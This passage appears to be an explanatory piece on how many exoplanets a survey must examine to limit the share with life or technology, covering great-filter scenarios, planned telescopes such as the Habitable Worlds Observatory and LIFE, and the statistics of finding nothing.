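If 5 per cent of planets had life, a survey would need to cover about 60 planets to have a 95 per cent chance of including an inhabited one. Finding no biosignatures on 60 planets would therefore limit the share with life to about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Finding no technosignatures on 60 inhabited planets would put the same limit on the share of inhabited planets with technology. But if only 5 per cent of the 60 planets surveyed had life, the search for technology would cover just three inhabited planets, and finding nothing would only limit that share to 64 per cent.

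They also estimated how large a survey would have to be in four different cases:

| Life on habitable planets | Technology on inhabited planets | Planets needed | Where the filter would probably be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | About 50 | Behind us, if there is one |
| Common | Rare | About 100 | In our recent past or our future |
| Rare | Common | About 300 | At the origin of life |
| Rare | Rare | About 3,000 | Unclear: Earth may be among the first, and a filter could still be ahead |

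Bostrom fears the second case, but a survey of 100 planets couldn't confirm it. Technology has existed for such a tiny part of the history of life on Earth that astronomers could easily find none on 100 similar worlds, even if all of them eventually produced civilisations that lasted thousands of years.

A limit of 5 per cent is also far too loose to locate the filter. If 5 per cent of the galaxy's 300 million habitable planets had life and 5 per cent of those had technology, there would still be 750,000 civilisations.

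The figure of 60 planets came from LUVOIR, a design for a space telescope with a 15-metre mirror. NASA is now studying a smaller successor, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, which astronomers hope will examine about 25 potentially habitable planets, probably in the 2040s. If it found no life, astronomers could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 11 per cent of such planets have detectable life. A European-led proposal, the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE), would observe in the mid-infrared, where industrial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons leave strong traces. Haqq-Misra and colleagues considered it the closest existing design to the telescope they wanted for finding technology.

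Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, recalculated the limits for these two missions using several priors. They found that 20 to 50 planets are enough to make the result depend little on the choice of prior, provided each observation gives a definite yes or no. If astronomers found no life on about 40 planets, they could say with 99.9 per cent confidence that fewer than 20 per cent of planets have it. About 80 planets without life would lower that limit to 10 per cent. Real observations would be less certain, and some of the planets might not be rocky. If each had a one-in-five chance of being the wrong kind, 80 observations would count as only 64.
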